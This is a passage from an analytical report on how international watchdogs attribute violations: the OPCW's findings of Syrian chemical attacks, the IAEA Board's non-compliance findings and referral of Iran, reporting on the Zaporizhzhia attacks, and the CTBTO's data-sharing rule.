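The case was weaker for the attack of 25 March, when a chlorine cylinder came through the roof of a hospital. Because chlorine is a common industrial chemical, the team accepted that traces of it were not decisive. The rebels had no aircraft there, and the team relied more on the cylinder, the hole in the roof, a video of the helicopter and the flight data.

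### What "reasonable grounds" meant in practice

The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", the same prudent-observer test that the UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine uses. The International Criminal Court's statute requires the same standard for an arrest warrant. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated to its members, critics of the first report wrote that this phrase showed the investigators were "unable to reach an unequivocal conclusion". Legally they had a point, because the standard is one for starting a prosecution. But the team went further than the standard required, writing that its conclusions were the only ones it could reasonably reach and that it could find no other plausible explanation for the evidence as a whole.

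The critics also argued that the government had no military need for gas. This argument is weak for the first two attacks, because on 25 March rebels had advanced to within five kilometres of Hama and could fire rockets at its airbase. It is stronger for the third, since the army was by then retaking ground quickly. But it concerns motive and does not explain the physical evidence.

### How high the team traced responsibility

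The team attributed the two sarin attacks to the 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division of the Syrian air force, and it concluded that the Syrian state had used chemical weapons. It had information that on 21 March senior officials of the Republican Guard passed orders to former members of the chemical weapons unit to prepare items for the defence of Hama. It also recorded that the commander-in-chief of the armed forces, President Bashar al-Assad, issued orders for chemical attacks, though he might have delegated the authority.

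The team reported that it could not establish the chain of command for these three attacks to its own standard. Its coordinator, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, said that "even if authority can be delegated, responsibility cannot" (The Times of Israel, *In first, watchdog says Syria responsible for 2017 chemical attacks*).

In the public version of its report, the OPCW named a state and a brigade but blacked out the names of individuals. Member states can read those names in a confidential annex, under the convention's rules on protected information.

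The team described its work as establishing facts for others to use, including a UN body that prepares evidence for war crimes trials. It explained that it was not a court and could not assign criminal responsibility, and that a final finding of non-compliance was up to the member states.

### Five reports, 2020 to 2026

The team has since applied the same method to four more attacks. All five reports were available to the public, with redactions.

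| Report issued | Attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force: sarin twice, chlorine once |
| 12 April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force: chlorine |
| 27 January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force: chlorine, killing 43 people the team could name |
| 22 February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State: mustard gas |
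| 21 January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force: chlorine, injuring 35 people the team could name |

The Syrian government dismissed the Saraqib report as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. The Marea report and the joint mechanism's findings against the Islamic State make it hard to argue that investigators looked only for evidence against the government.

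Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, while the team was investigating the attack on Kafr Zeita. The new government was the first in Syria to cooperate with the team, giving it full access to the country and documents from the time of the attack. In its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team concluded that a helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder about 300 metres from a hospital. The helicopter was operating under the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit. The team looked for concrete information to support the old government's denials and found none.

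Access to Syria helped the team but was not essential. In each of its four earlier reports, the team named a perpetrator without entering the country, using fragments, laboratory work, flight data and records from friendly governments. The ceasefire monitors in Ukraine had little such evidence for most of the violations they recorded, and they had no team that could spend nine months on three attacks.

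The reports were slow, however. The Douma report came nearly five years after the attack, and the Kafr Zeita report more than nine. Governments that wanted to act did not wait for an official finding of blame. American missiles hit Shayrat three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, more than six months before the joint mechanism named Syria as responsible. France, the United Kingdom and the United States struck Syria together a week after the Douma attack.

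### What followed for Syria at the OPCW

The first report went to the Executive Council, which made the judgment that the team had declined to make. On 9 July 2020 it condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. It gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities used for the Ltamenah attacks and any chemical weapons it still had, and to clear up the gaps in its 2013 declaration.

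Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold any office in the organisation. The 15 included Syria, Russia, China and Iran, according to the Oman Observer. It was the first time the OPCW had done this to a member.

The penalty was small compared with the offence. Syria remained a member, bound by every obligation, and Russia's veto prevented sanctions and a referral to the International Criminal Court. In 2018, Meier had doubted that public shaming would be enough to make Syria comply.

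The suspension was supposed to last until Syria had met all the Council's demands, but the change of government mattered more. On 8 February 2025 the Director-General met Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus. The delegation included a member of the investigation team, and no one from the team had been to Syria before (OPCW, 2026). In November 2025 the Conference gave the Council the power to restore Syria's rights on the basis of progress, adding that the decision created no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025).

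The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal that 67 states sponsored. Abdulghany (2026), who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria had not met the original condition. Ten days before the decision, 19 of the 26 questions that the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration were still open. Abdulghany stresses that the decision does not affect the criminal responsibility of those who planned or carried out the attacks.

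In May 2026 inspectors reported finding dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that the old government had not declared, according to the Associated Press (2026), and Syria amended its declaration in June. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the members in November that her teams had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The finds contradict Assad's claim to have given up his weapons, one of his government's main defences against the team's conclusion, though they do not show who bombed Ltamenah.

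### Salisbury: a chemical without a culprit

While the OPCW was acquiring the power to name perpetrators in Syria, it was investigating an attack in England without that power. On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, which any member can request to support its own investigation.

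OPCW inspectors took samples, and independent laboratories confirmed the British identification of the chemical. The public summary did not name the chemical or discuss who had made or used it. Only a confidential version for member states gave the name. Western governments expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats based on their own conclusions.

The decision of June 2018 shows the same caution. It condemns Syria by name for the attacks that the joint mechanism had attributed to it. Beyond that, the members were willing to repeat one government's accusation against an armed group, but not against another state. The decision repeats Iraq's finding that the Islamic State had used chemical weapons in Iraq. On Salisbury, it condemns the use of a nerve agent and notes that Britain had identified it as a Novichok, a type developed in the Soviet Union, but it does not mention Britain's accusation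 against Russia. It also names no suspect in the killing of the North Korean leader's half-brother with VX, another nerve agent, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017.

### Ukraine: the victim names, the OPCW checks

Since 2024 OPCW teams have made similar assistance visits to Ukraine, which accuses Russian troops of using tear gas against its trenches. Police may use tear gas, but the convention bans it as a method of warfare. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that two laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. It did not say who had used the grenade.

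The difference comes from the 2018 decision. Paragraph 10 obliges the Secretariat to look for perpetrators, but only in Syria. Elsewhere, under paragraph 20, the Director-General "can" provide experts to help identify the perpetrators if a member investigating an attack on its own territory asks for them. In Syria the government itself was the suspect, so a rule that depended on its request would have produced nothing. The British and Ukrainian governments were accusers, though Britain could not have used paragraph 20 at the time of the Salisbury attack, which came before the decision.

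Ukraine could have asked for such help from the start. So far, Kyiv has named the perpetrator and the OPCW has checked how it handles the evidence. In November 2026 Ukraine presented a 79-page report that blamed Russian troops for a tear-gas attack in 2024, and the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of evidence met the organisation's standards (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). This gives outsiders much more than laboratory results, but they must still decide whether Ukraine's reasoning is sound. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, claimed that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

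Officials from 34 countries and the European Union used the occasion to urge Russia to stop, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Two days earlier, Tarabrin had told Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that Russia regularly gives the OPCW evidence of Ukraine using toxic chemicals. No OPCW team has a mandate like the Syria team's to investigate either accusation and name those responsible.

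## The nuclear watchdog: inspectors report, governments judge

The OPCW's investigators named a Syrian air force brigade and left governments to decide whether Syria had broken the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for some proposals for an international AI regulator, has long divided the work in much the same way. One of its main tasks is to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member apart from the five recognised nuclear powers must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency, declare all its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the declaration.

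Because each agreement binds one government, the agency seldom has to identify the violator. If inspectors find undeclared uranium, the state has to account for it, much as the 1949 armistice agreements made a government answer for attacks from territory it controlled. The arguments are about whether the facts amount to a breach and who should declare one.

### From a swipe sample to a vote

Inspectors count and weigh nuclear material, put seals on containers and service the cameras that watch them. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because laboratories can detect uranium particles too small to see. Analysts in Vienna combine the results with satellite images and information from governments, including their intelligence services. The staff answer to the Director General, who has been the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi since 2019. He reports to the Board of Governors.

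The Board consists of 35 states. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mainly for their nuclear expertise, and the agency's annual conference of all members elects the other 22. The United States, Russia and China always have seats. Most decisions need only a majority of the states voting yes or no, and no state has a veto.

Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who must pass the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to put right any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and it "shall report the non-compliance to all members and to the Security Council" and the UN General Assembly. If the state still fails to act, the agency can withdraw its assistance and suspend the state's membership rights.

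Although this, read literally, makes the inspectors the first to decide that a state has not complied, Directors General have tended to describe "failures" and "breaches" and leave the term "non-compliance" to the Board. Sanaa Alvira, in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, describes the staff's role as technical and the Board's decision as one that can be political. She also points out that non-compliance has no agreed definition. The term appears in neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements, and the agency's glossary, which has no legal force, defines it only as a violation of a safeguards agreement. This gives the Board considerable freedom, since the duty to report begins only once it has found non-compliance.

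The safeguards agreements provide a second route to the Security Council. Under Article 19, the Board may report a state if it finds the inspectors "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of safeguarded material to weapons. Reporting is optional under this article but compulsory under the Statute.

### What the careful phrases mean

The double negative in Article 19 is easy to misread as an accusation. A state can fail this test without diverting any uranium, for example by removing the agency's cameras, because inspectors can then no longer rule out diversion. Alvira stresses that the agency does not have to prove that a secret weapons programme exists, and that a finding of non-compliance does not confirm one.

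This puts the burden on the state, which makes a safeguards finding easier to reach than an attribution like those the OPCW's Syria team made. That team had to show who dropped the bombs and drew no conclusion from Syria's refusal to cooperate, whereas in a safeguards case refusing to cooperate can itself be the breach.

The agency's yearly conclusions have similar gaps. For some states it concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The Additional Protocol is a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For a state that does not apply it, the agency can at best conclude that the *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. Leaving out "all" means that the agency cannot rule out hidden material.

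Other phrases come up repeatedly in the agency's reports on Iran:

- "Continuity of knowledge" is an unbroken record of where material has been, based on seals, cameras and inspections. Once the agency loses it, inspectors have to reconstruct the history and may not fully succeed.
- "Not in a position to determine" usually comes before a list of possibilities. Missing uranium may have been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards, and the agency does not choose between them.
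- "No longer outstanding" means that the agency has stopped pursuing a question. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, note that the agency explicitly distinguishes this from "resolved".

### What the public gets to read

The Director General's reports to the Board are marked "For official use only" and go to member states, though journalists often see them the same day. The Board can decide to publish them, as it did in June 2025 with its resolution on Iran and the reports behind it. The IAEA has also put a later report on its website with that marking still on the first page. The Board votes in private, and the public learns the result from diplomats who talk to reporters.

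Information circulars are public from the start, and a state can have its own reply issued as one, as Iran often has. The inspectors' raw data stay confidential because the safeguards agreements require the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Outsiders can therefore read the accusation, the main reasons for it and the state's defence, but they cannot check the measurements.

### Iran: the finding of 2005 and the referral of 2006

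In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, to a few per cent for reactor fuel and around 90 per cent for bombs. Over the following year inspectors established that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years. In November 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported a long series of breaches but said he had so far seen no evidence linking them to a weapons programme.

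Under the Statute, this could have led directly to a finding of non-compliance and a report to the Security Council. The Board deplored Iran's conduct but made no finding, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment. Iran resumed part of its nuclear work in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance. The Board had known about most of those breaches for two years, but the state of the negotiations had changed.

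The Board also postponed the report to the Security Council, saying it would decide the timing and content later. On 4 February 2006, after Iran had broken the seals at Natanz, the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran. Albright and colleagues call the September 2005 decision the first referral, while Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* dates it to February 2006. The later date is better because the 2005 resolution postponed the report.

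In response to a vote in which the inspectors had taken no part, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been observing voluntarily, and the inspectors lost access. The Security Council did, however, order Iran to halt enrichment, and it then imposed several rounds of sanctions, which it suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal.

### The report of 31 May 2025

The second case began in 2018, when Israeli agents took an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later revealed the address of a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and at two other places, Varamin and Marivan, in 2020. They found man-made uranium particles at all three. Iran had not declared nuclear activity at any of them.

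The Board passed four resolutions between 2020 and June 2024 asking Iran to explain. In November 2024, a fifth also requested a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of undeclared nuclear material, according to the introduction to the IAEA report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, which Grossi delivered on 31 May 2025.

In the 22-page report, the agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian. It assessed that these sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. It did not know where these items were at the time of the report.

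Albright and colleagues, who had wanted Iran referred to the Security Council, set out the evidence on each site. The agency assessed that Iranian scientists made neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb, from uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian in 2003. The metal came from about ten kilograms that a Tehran laboratory had produced but not declared, some of which is still missing. Iranian scientists also ran four explosive tests at Marivan with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. Albright and colleagues criticise the agency for describing a "structured" programme without naming it as Amad, Iran's crash effort to build a bomb.

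The word suits an agency that has to account for nuclear material. The agency can show that uranium went undeclared and that the work was organised, and readers will easily recognise that an implosion system is for a nuclear weapon. The agency was more explicit in 2015, when it reported a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device.

### 12 June 2025 and the day after

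On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The IAEA's resolution, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), contains three separate findings:

1. Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material constitute non-compliance under Article XII.C.
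2. The agency is not able to verify that there has been no diversion, which is the test in Article 19.
3. The Director General's inability to give assurance that the programme is exclusively peaceful raises questions for the Security Council.

The breach in the first finding is that Iran did not cooperate over the material. The Board did not accuse Iran of building a bomb. As in 2005, it put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

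Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June but never did. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

Alvira cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it to justify going to war. The resolution can hardly have caused the attack, since Netanyahu said that he had ordered the preparations in November 2024 and had first planned to strike in April. But it probably helped Israel present the attack as a response to an official finding, although the finding did not state what many people took it to mean. In an interview a few days later, Grossi said that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon, and that military action was a political decision unconnected with its reports. An Iranian spokesman replied that Grossi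 had said this too late.

### How Iran retaliated

Iran aimed most of its response at the agency. Parliament voted to suspend cooperation, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law on 2 July, and the last inspectors left two days later. The hardline newspaper *Kayhan* called for Grossi's execution as an Israeli spy.

Inspectors later returned to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a procedure for returning to the bombed sites, but by November Iran had taken no steps to carry it out. On 20 November the Board urged Iran to account for its enriched uranium. Araghchi then declared the Cairo agreement terminated and blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, notes that Iran had already called the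 agreement void before the vote, so the resolution set the inspectors back less than Araghchi implied.

Iran had done similar things before, taking down 27 of the agency's cameras after a critical resolution in June 2022. The division of labour between the staff and the Board is supposed to keep the inspectors' work technical, but a government that wants to punish the Board can retaliate only against the inspectors.

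### Fifteen months to a referral

Another war took up part of the fifteen months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand a full account of the uranium stockpile, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026). In that resolution, the Board said only that it would "stand ready" to settle the timing of its report to the Security Council (IAEA, 2026).

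On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to make the report, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which proposed the resolution, argued in a statement published by the UK government (2026) that the Statute makes reporting mandatory, and that the Board had delayed it in June and September 2025 to give Iran time to choose a different path. So the Board had treated a rule containing the word "shall" as one it could postpone, as it had in 2005.

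| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demand for cooperation and information | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demand for a full account of the stockpile | 21 | 3 | 10 |
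| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The finding of non-compliance behind Iran's referral predates the current war and concerns the unexplained uranium traces, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the Director General was to send the Council the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report. The Council would therefore receive the complaint about the traces together with the one about Iran shutting inspectors out of the bombed sites.

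The Security Council is unlikely to do much with the inspectors' findings. Russia and China voted to refer Iran to the Council in 2006 but voted against doing so in 2026, and either can veto new sanctions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the two governments and Iran said that the 2026 decision had no legal basis and risked politicising what "should fundamentally remain a technical matter". The old UN sanctions returned in September 2025 under a clause of the nuclear deal that prevented any permanent member from vetoing their return. Russia and China do not recognise that return, and Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported that the committee responsible for enforcing the sanctions was paralysed when the referral arrived.

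### Iran after the referral

In October 2026 Grossi asked Iran at a Security Council meeting to grant immediate access, which he called its legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not resume while President Trump was threatening further attacks. Iran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Grossi passed this on to member states in a confidential report, which Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes.

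Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that it does not mean Iran has one. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but inspectors have not seen it since the strikes. They still do not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency called the situation "a matter of proliferation concern" without guessing what had become of the uranium.

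At the Board meeting of 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV.

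Najafi has a point about the cause, because the bombing interrupted inspections at the damaged sites. But Iran could still tell the agency where the uranium is, and it has not done so.

### Is the agency partial?

Before the vote of June 2025, Iran set out its case in a reply that the IAEA issued as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran complained mainly that the agency had relied on material from Israel, which had killed Iranian nuclear scientists and sabotaged Iranian plants. It called the documents forged and the photographs unreliable. It also argued that the Board had closed the file on Iran's past activities in December 2015, that Grossi had exceeded his mandate by reopening it, and that the NPT does not forbid enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

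Iran also said that its security services had found further signs of sabotage, and that sabotage was the most likely source of the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin. If saboteurs planted the uranium, Iran had nothing to declare, so this claim turns a question about accounting for nuclear material into one about who put it there.

The agency answers that it does not take intelligence at face value. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, said so in October 2018, days after Netanyahu publicly revealed the warehouse. The agency says it bases its assessments on all relevant information available to it. On 9 June 2025, according to the IAEA, Grossi told the Board that the agency was playing an "important, impartial part", though he was referring to its role in the diplomacy with Iran.

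The evidence for the agency's findings is stronger at some sites than at others. At Turquzabad and Varamin, Israel supplied the lead, but the agency's inspectors took the samples. Sabotage might explain stray particles, but it is harder to reconcile with satellite images of containers coming and going for years, or with the removal of items in 2018, after which nobody could say where they were. At Lavisan-Shian, Iran had cleared the ground so thoroughly by 2004 that sampling was impossible, and the agency depended more on documents and on the uranium missing from the Tehran laboratory. The claims about bomb components at Marivan also depend a good deal on material that outsiders cannot examine. Iran's objection is stronger there, though its own demolition work is one reason better evidence does not exist.

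The 2015 decision closed the Board's consideration of the earlier questions. But the samples date from 2019 and 2020, and closing those questions could not oblige the agency to ignore undeclared uranium it found later.

A long-standing member of the agency's safeguards department, who blogs as Soldier of the Pen (2025), calls Iran's accusations of political pressure on the department unjustified, but writes that some of Iran's points "ring true". Iran may also have abused the agency's trust. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency has conclusive evidence that Iran obtained confidential agency documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

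Iran has a stronger case against the Board. In September 2026 one sponsor of the resolution was at war with Iran, and its forces had destroyed five Iranian tankers that same week, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). A court would disqualify a judge in that position, but the Board has no such rule. Iran's allies vote too, so each side can describe the other's votes as political.

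### Breaches the Board did not call non-compliance

The charge of double standards goes back to 2004. That August, South Korea told the agency that its scientists had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. It had not declared either experiment, which ElBaradei called a matter of "serious concern". In November the Board's chair, summing up the discussion, noted that the quantities were small, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued and that South Korea was cooperating. The Board passed no resolution and did not report the case to the Security Council.

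A few months later the agency reported that Egypt had failed to declare uranium and several experiments at its nuclear research centre near Cairo. ElBaradei called the failures a "matter of concern", and again the Board made no finding of non-compliance. Six months later the Board found Iran in non-compliance.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department until 2005, has argued that both cases were plainly non-compliance and that letting them pass set a bad precedent. On this view, the Board confused the factual question of whether a state broke its agreement with judgements about how much the breach matters and what the Security Council should do. By refusing to answer the factual question because it was relaxed about the breaches, the Board made every later finding look like a political choice.

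The Board's defenders can point to real differences between the two cases. Iran had hidden a programme for 18 years and was building an industrial plant, whereas South Korea had itself disclosed a few experiments. The Board had also been lenient with Iran for two years while the Europeans were negotiating.

But the Statute makes no exception for small quantities or prompt confessions. In March 2004 the Board declared Libya in non-compliance after Libya had given up a secret weapons programme, but it reported the case to the Security Council for information only and praised Libya's cooperation. It could have treated South Korea and Egypt the same way later. The likeliest reason it didn't is that it wanted to spare friendly governments embarrassment. Goldschmidt's criticism seems right, and it applies to the governments on the Board, since the staff had reported the facts in all these cases.

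### Who attacked the Zaporizhzhia plant?

In safeguards cases, the agency names the state and argues about whether it committed a breach. The agency is much less willing to name the attacker when someone attacks a nuclear plant in a war, even though the breach is obvious.

In March 2022 Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest nuclear plant in Europe. Russia and Ukraine have since accused each other of firing on it. The agency has kept a small team of experts there since September 2022. At the Security Council in May 2023, Grossi asked both sides to observe five principles, the first of which barred attacks on the plant or from it. He said the agency would report violations publicly. It has since reported explosions, drone strikes and severed power lines without saying who was responsible.

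Grossi has given lack of proof as the reason. After drones struck the plant in April 2024, slightly damaging the roof over one reactor, he told reporters at the UN that the agency could not establish who had sent them. When a fire damaged a cooling tower that August, the experts thought it unlikely that it had started at the tower's base, but they could not identify the cause.

Three incidents in 2026 show how the agency words its statements:

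- On 15 July Russia informed the agency that a drone had killed the plant's chief engineer. Grossi condemned "the reported incident" as an unacceptable attack on the plant and its management, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026). He also called for an end to all attacks on nuclear sites and their staff, as Xinhua's *IAEA condemns reported drone strike killing ZNPP chief engineer* (2026) reports.
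- On 18 August a drone exploded at a bus stop that plant workers use, causing 16 casualties. The plant's director told the agency's team that one person had died. Grossi called on "the military commanders responsible" to stop, without saying whose they were, according to Xinhua's *IAEA condemns attack targeting Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant staff* (2026).
- On 9 November drones killed an electrician from the plant and a worker from a nearby thermal power station. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, blamed Ukraine. The agency named no attacker, as Katola (2026), in *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, reported. The agency's record then listed three deaths among plant staff since 29 October, one of them only alleged by Russian officials.

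The Russian broadcaster RT complained in the headline of *Jefe del OIEA condena ataques contra la mayor planta nuclear de Europa* (RT en Español, 2026) that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, avoids blaming Kyiv. In the first years of Russia's occupation of the plant, it was usually Ukraine and its allies that wanted the agency to blame Russia.

In many of these cases, the agency has a good reason not to name an attacker, because it lacks evidence. Its staff at the plant are nuclear specialists, and much of what they learn about an attack comes from the plant's Russian-installed management. Ukraine is the obvious suspect when a drone kills workers in a Russian-held town, but each side has accused the other of staging attacks. Ruling out a staged attack would require debris, flight data and investigators with a mandate to use them. In the July case, the agency had not even independently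 confirmed the death.

Access probably also matters. The experts live at a plant under Russian control and cannot travel there safely without assurances from both armies. In October 2025, after the plant had gone a month without outside power, the agency arranged local ceasefires so that engineers could repair the lines, as the OSCE's monitors had done further east. This would have been harder if the agency had just accused one of the armies. Grossi does not give access as a reason, and in most cases the evidence of who attacked is too thin to show whether he would name an attacker if he could prove who it was.

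The IAEA has named attackers when nobody disputed the facts. On 13 June 2025 it stated that Israel had launched the military operation against Iran's nuclear sites, which Israel had itself announced. In 2022 the agency's Board of Governors passed two resolutions, each by 26 votes to 2, that deplored Russia's actions against Ukraine's nuclear sites. Russia did not deny that its troops were at the Zaporizhzhia plant.

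## The nuclear test-ban organisation: sharing the data and leaving the verdict to states

The IAEA has a Board that votes on breaches, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, currently has no committee to vote on its measurements. It runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions, all of which the 1996 treaty bans, however small. Its staff tell member states when and where an event happened and how closely it resembles an explosion. Each government then decides for itself whether somebody has tested a bomb.

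### From a tremor to a bulletin

When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016). The organisation had certified 307 of these 337 facilities by February 2026.

| Type of station | Number planned | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | 50 | Waves in the ground, sent to Vienna without interruption |
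| Seismic, auxiliary | 120 | The same, sent when Vienna asks |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air; 40 also measure noble gases such as xenon |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |

The host states own and operate the stations, under the authority of the organisation's secretariat. The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where computers look for signals at different stations that could have come from one event. A wave reaches nearer stations first, so the differences in arrival time give the location. Analysts then correct the results and issue a reviewed bulletin with the time, place and size of each event and the margins of error.

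The data centre also screens the events against standard criteria and removes those that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear. A very deep earthquake is easy to exclude, for example, because nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down. The bulletin gives a numerical measure of how well each event meets the criteria. Events that remain are not necessarily suspicious, since a small earthquake may produce too little data to be excluded.

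Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place, but a large chemical explosion produces much the same waves as a nuclear one. To prove that an explosion was nuclear, the organisation needs radioactive traces, and a well-sealed underground test may not release any.

### The rule that states judge

Under the Protocol to the treaty (CTBTO, 2022), the data centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements" about what an event was, and those judgements "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". In return, every member has an equal right to all the data, raw and processed.

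The treaty does not explain why the negotiators chose this rule, but other provisions suggest some reasons. A state may use its own satellites and sensors to support a complaint. Governments with such equipment probably did not want an international official to contradict them on the basis of the network alone, or to have to share their secrets to better inform that official. Announcing that a state had tested a bomb would also amount to accusing it of breaking the treaty's central rule, and the negotiators gave questions of non-compliance to a council of member states.

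If a member asks, the data centre must help it identify the source of an event, normally without charge. This rule was a concession to countries with few seismologists. The centre's staff can do the analysis, but the result counts as the requesting state's own product. All other members can see it.

The wording does not actually forbid the organisation's officials to give an opinion. It means that their opinion settles nothing.

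### What the treaty cannot yet do

By February 2026, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it. It takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO is formally still a preparatory commission. It runs the monitoring network but cannot use the treaty's other means of investigating a suspected test.

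The most important of these is on-site inspection. Any member could request an inspection, citing data from the network, its own intelligence or both. An Executive Council of 51 states would have 96 hours to decide, and approval would require 30 votes. Up to 40 inspectors, none of them from the accusing or the accused state, would arrive within six days of the request. They could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, which could be extended by 70, and could drill if the Council agreed.

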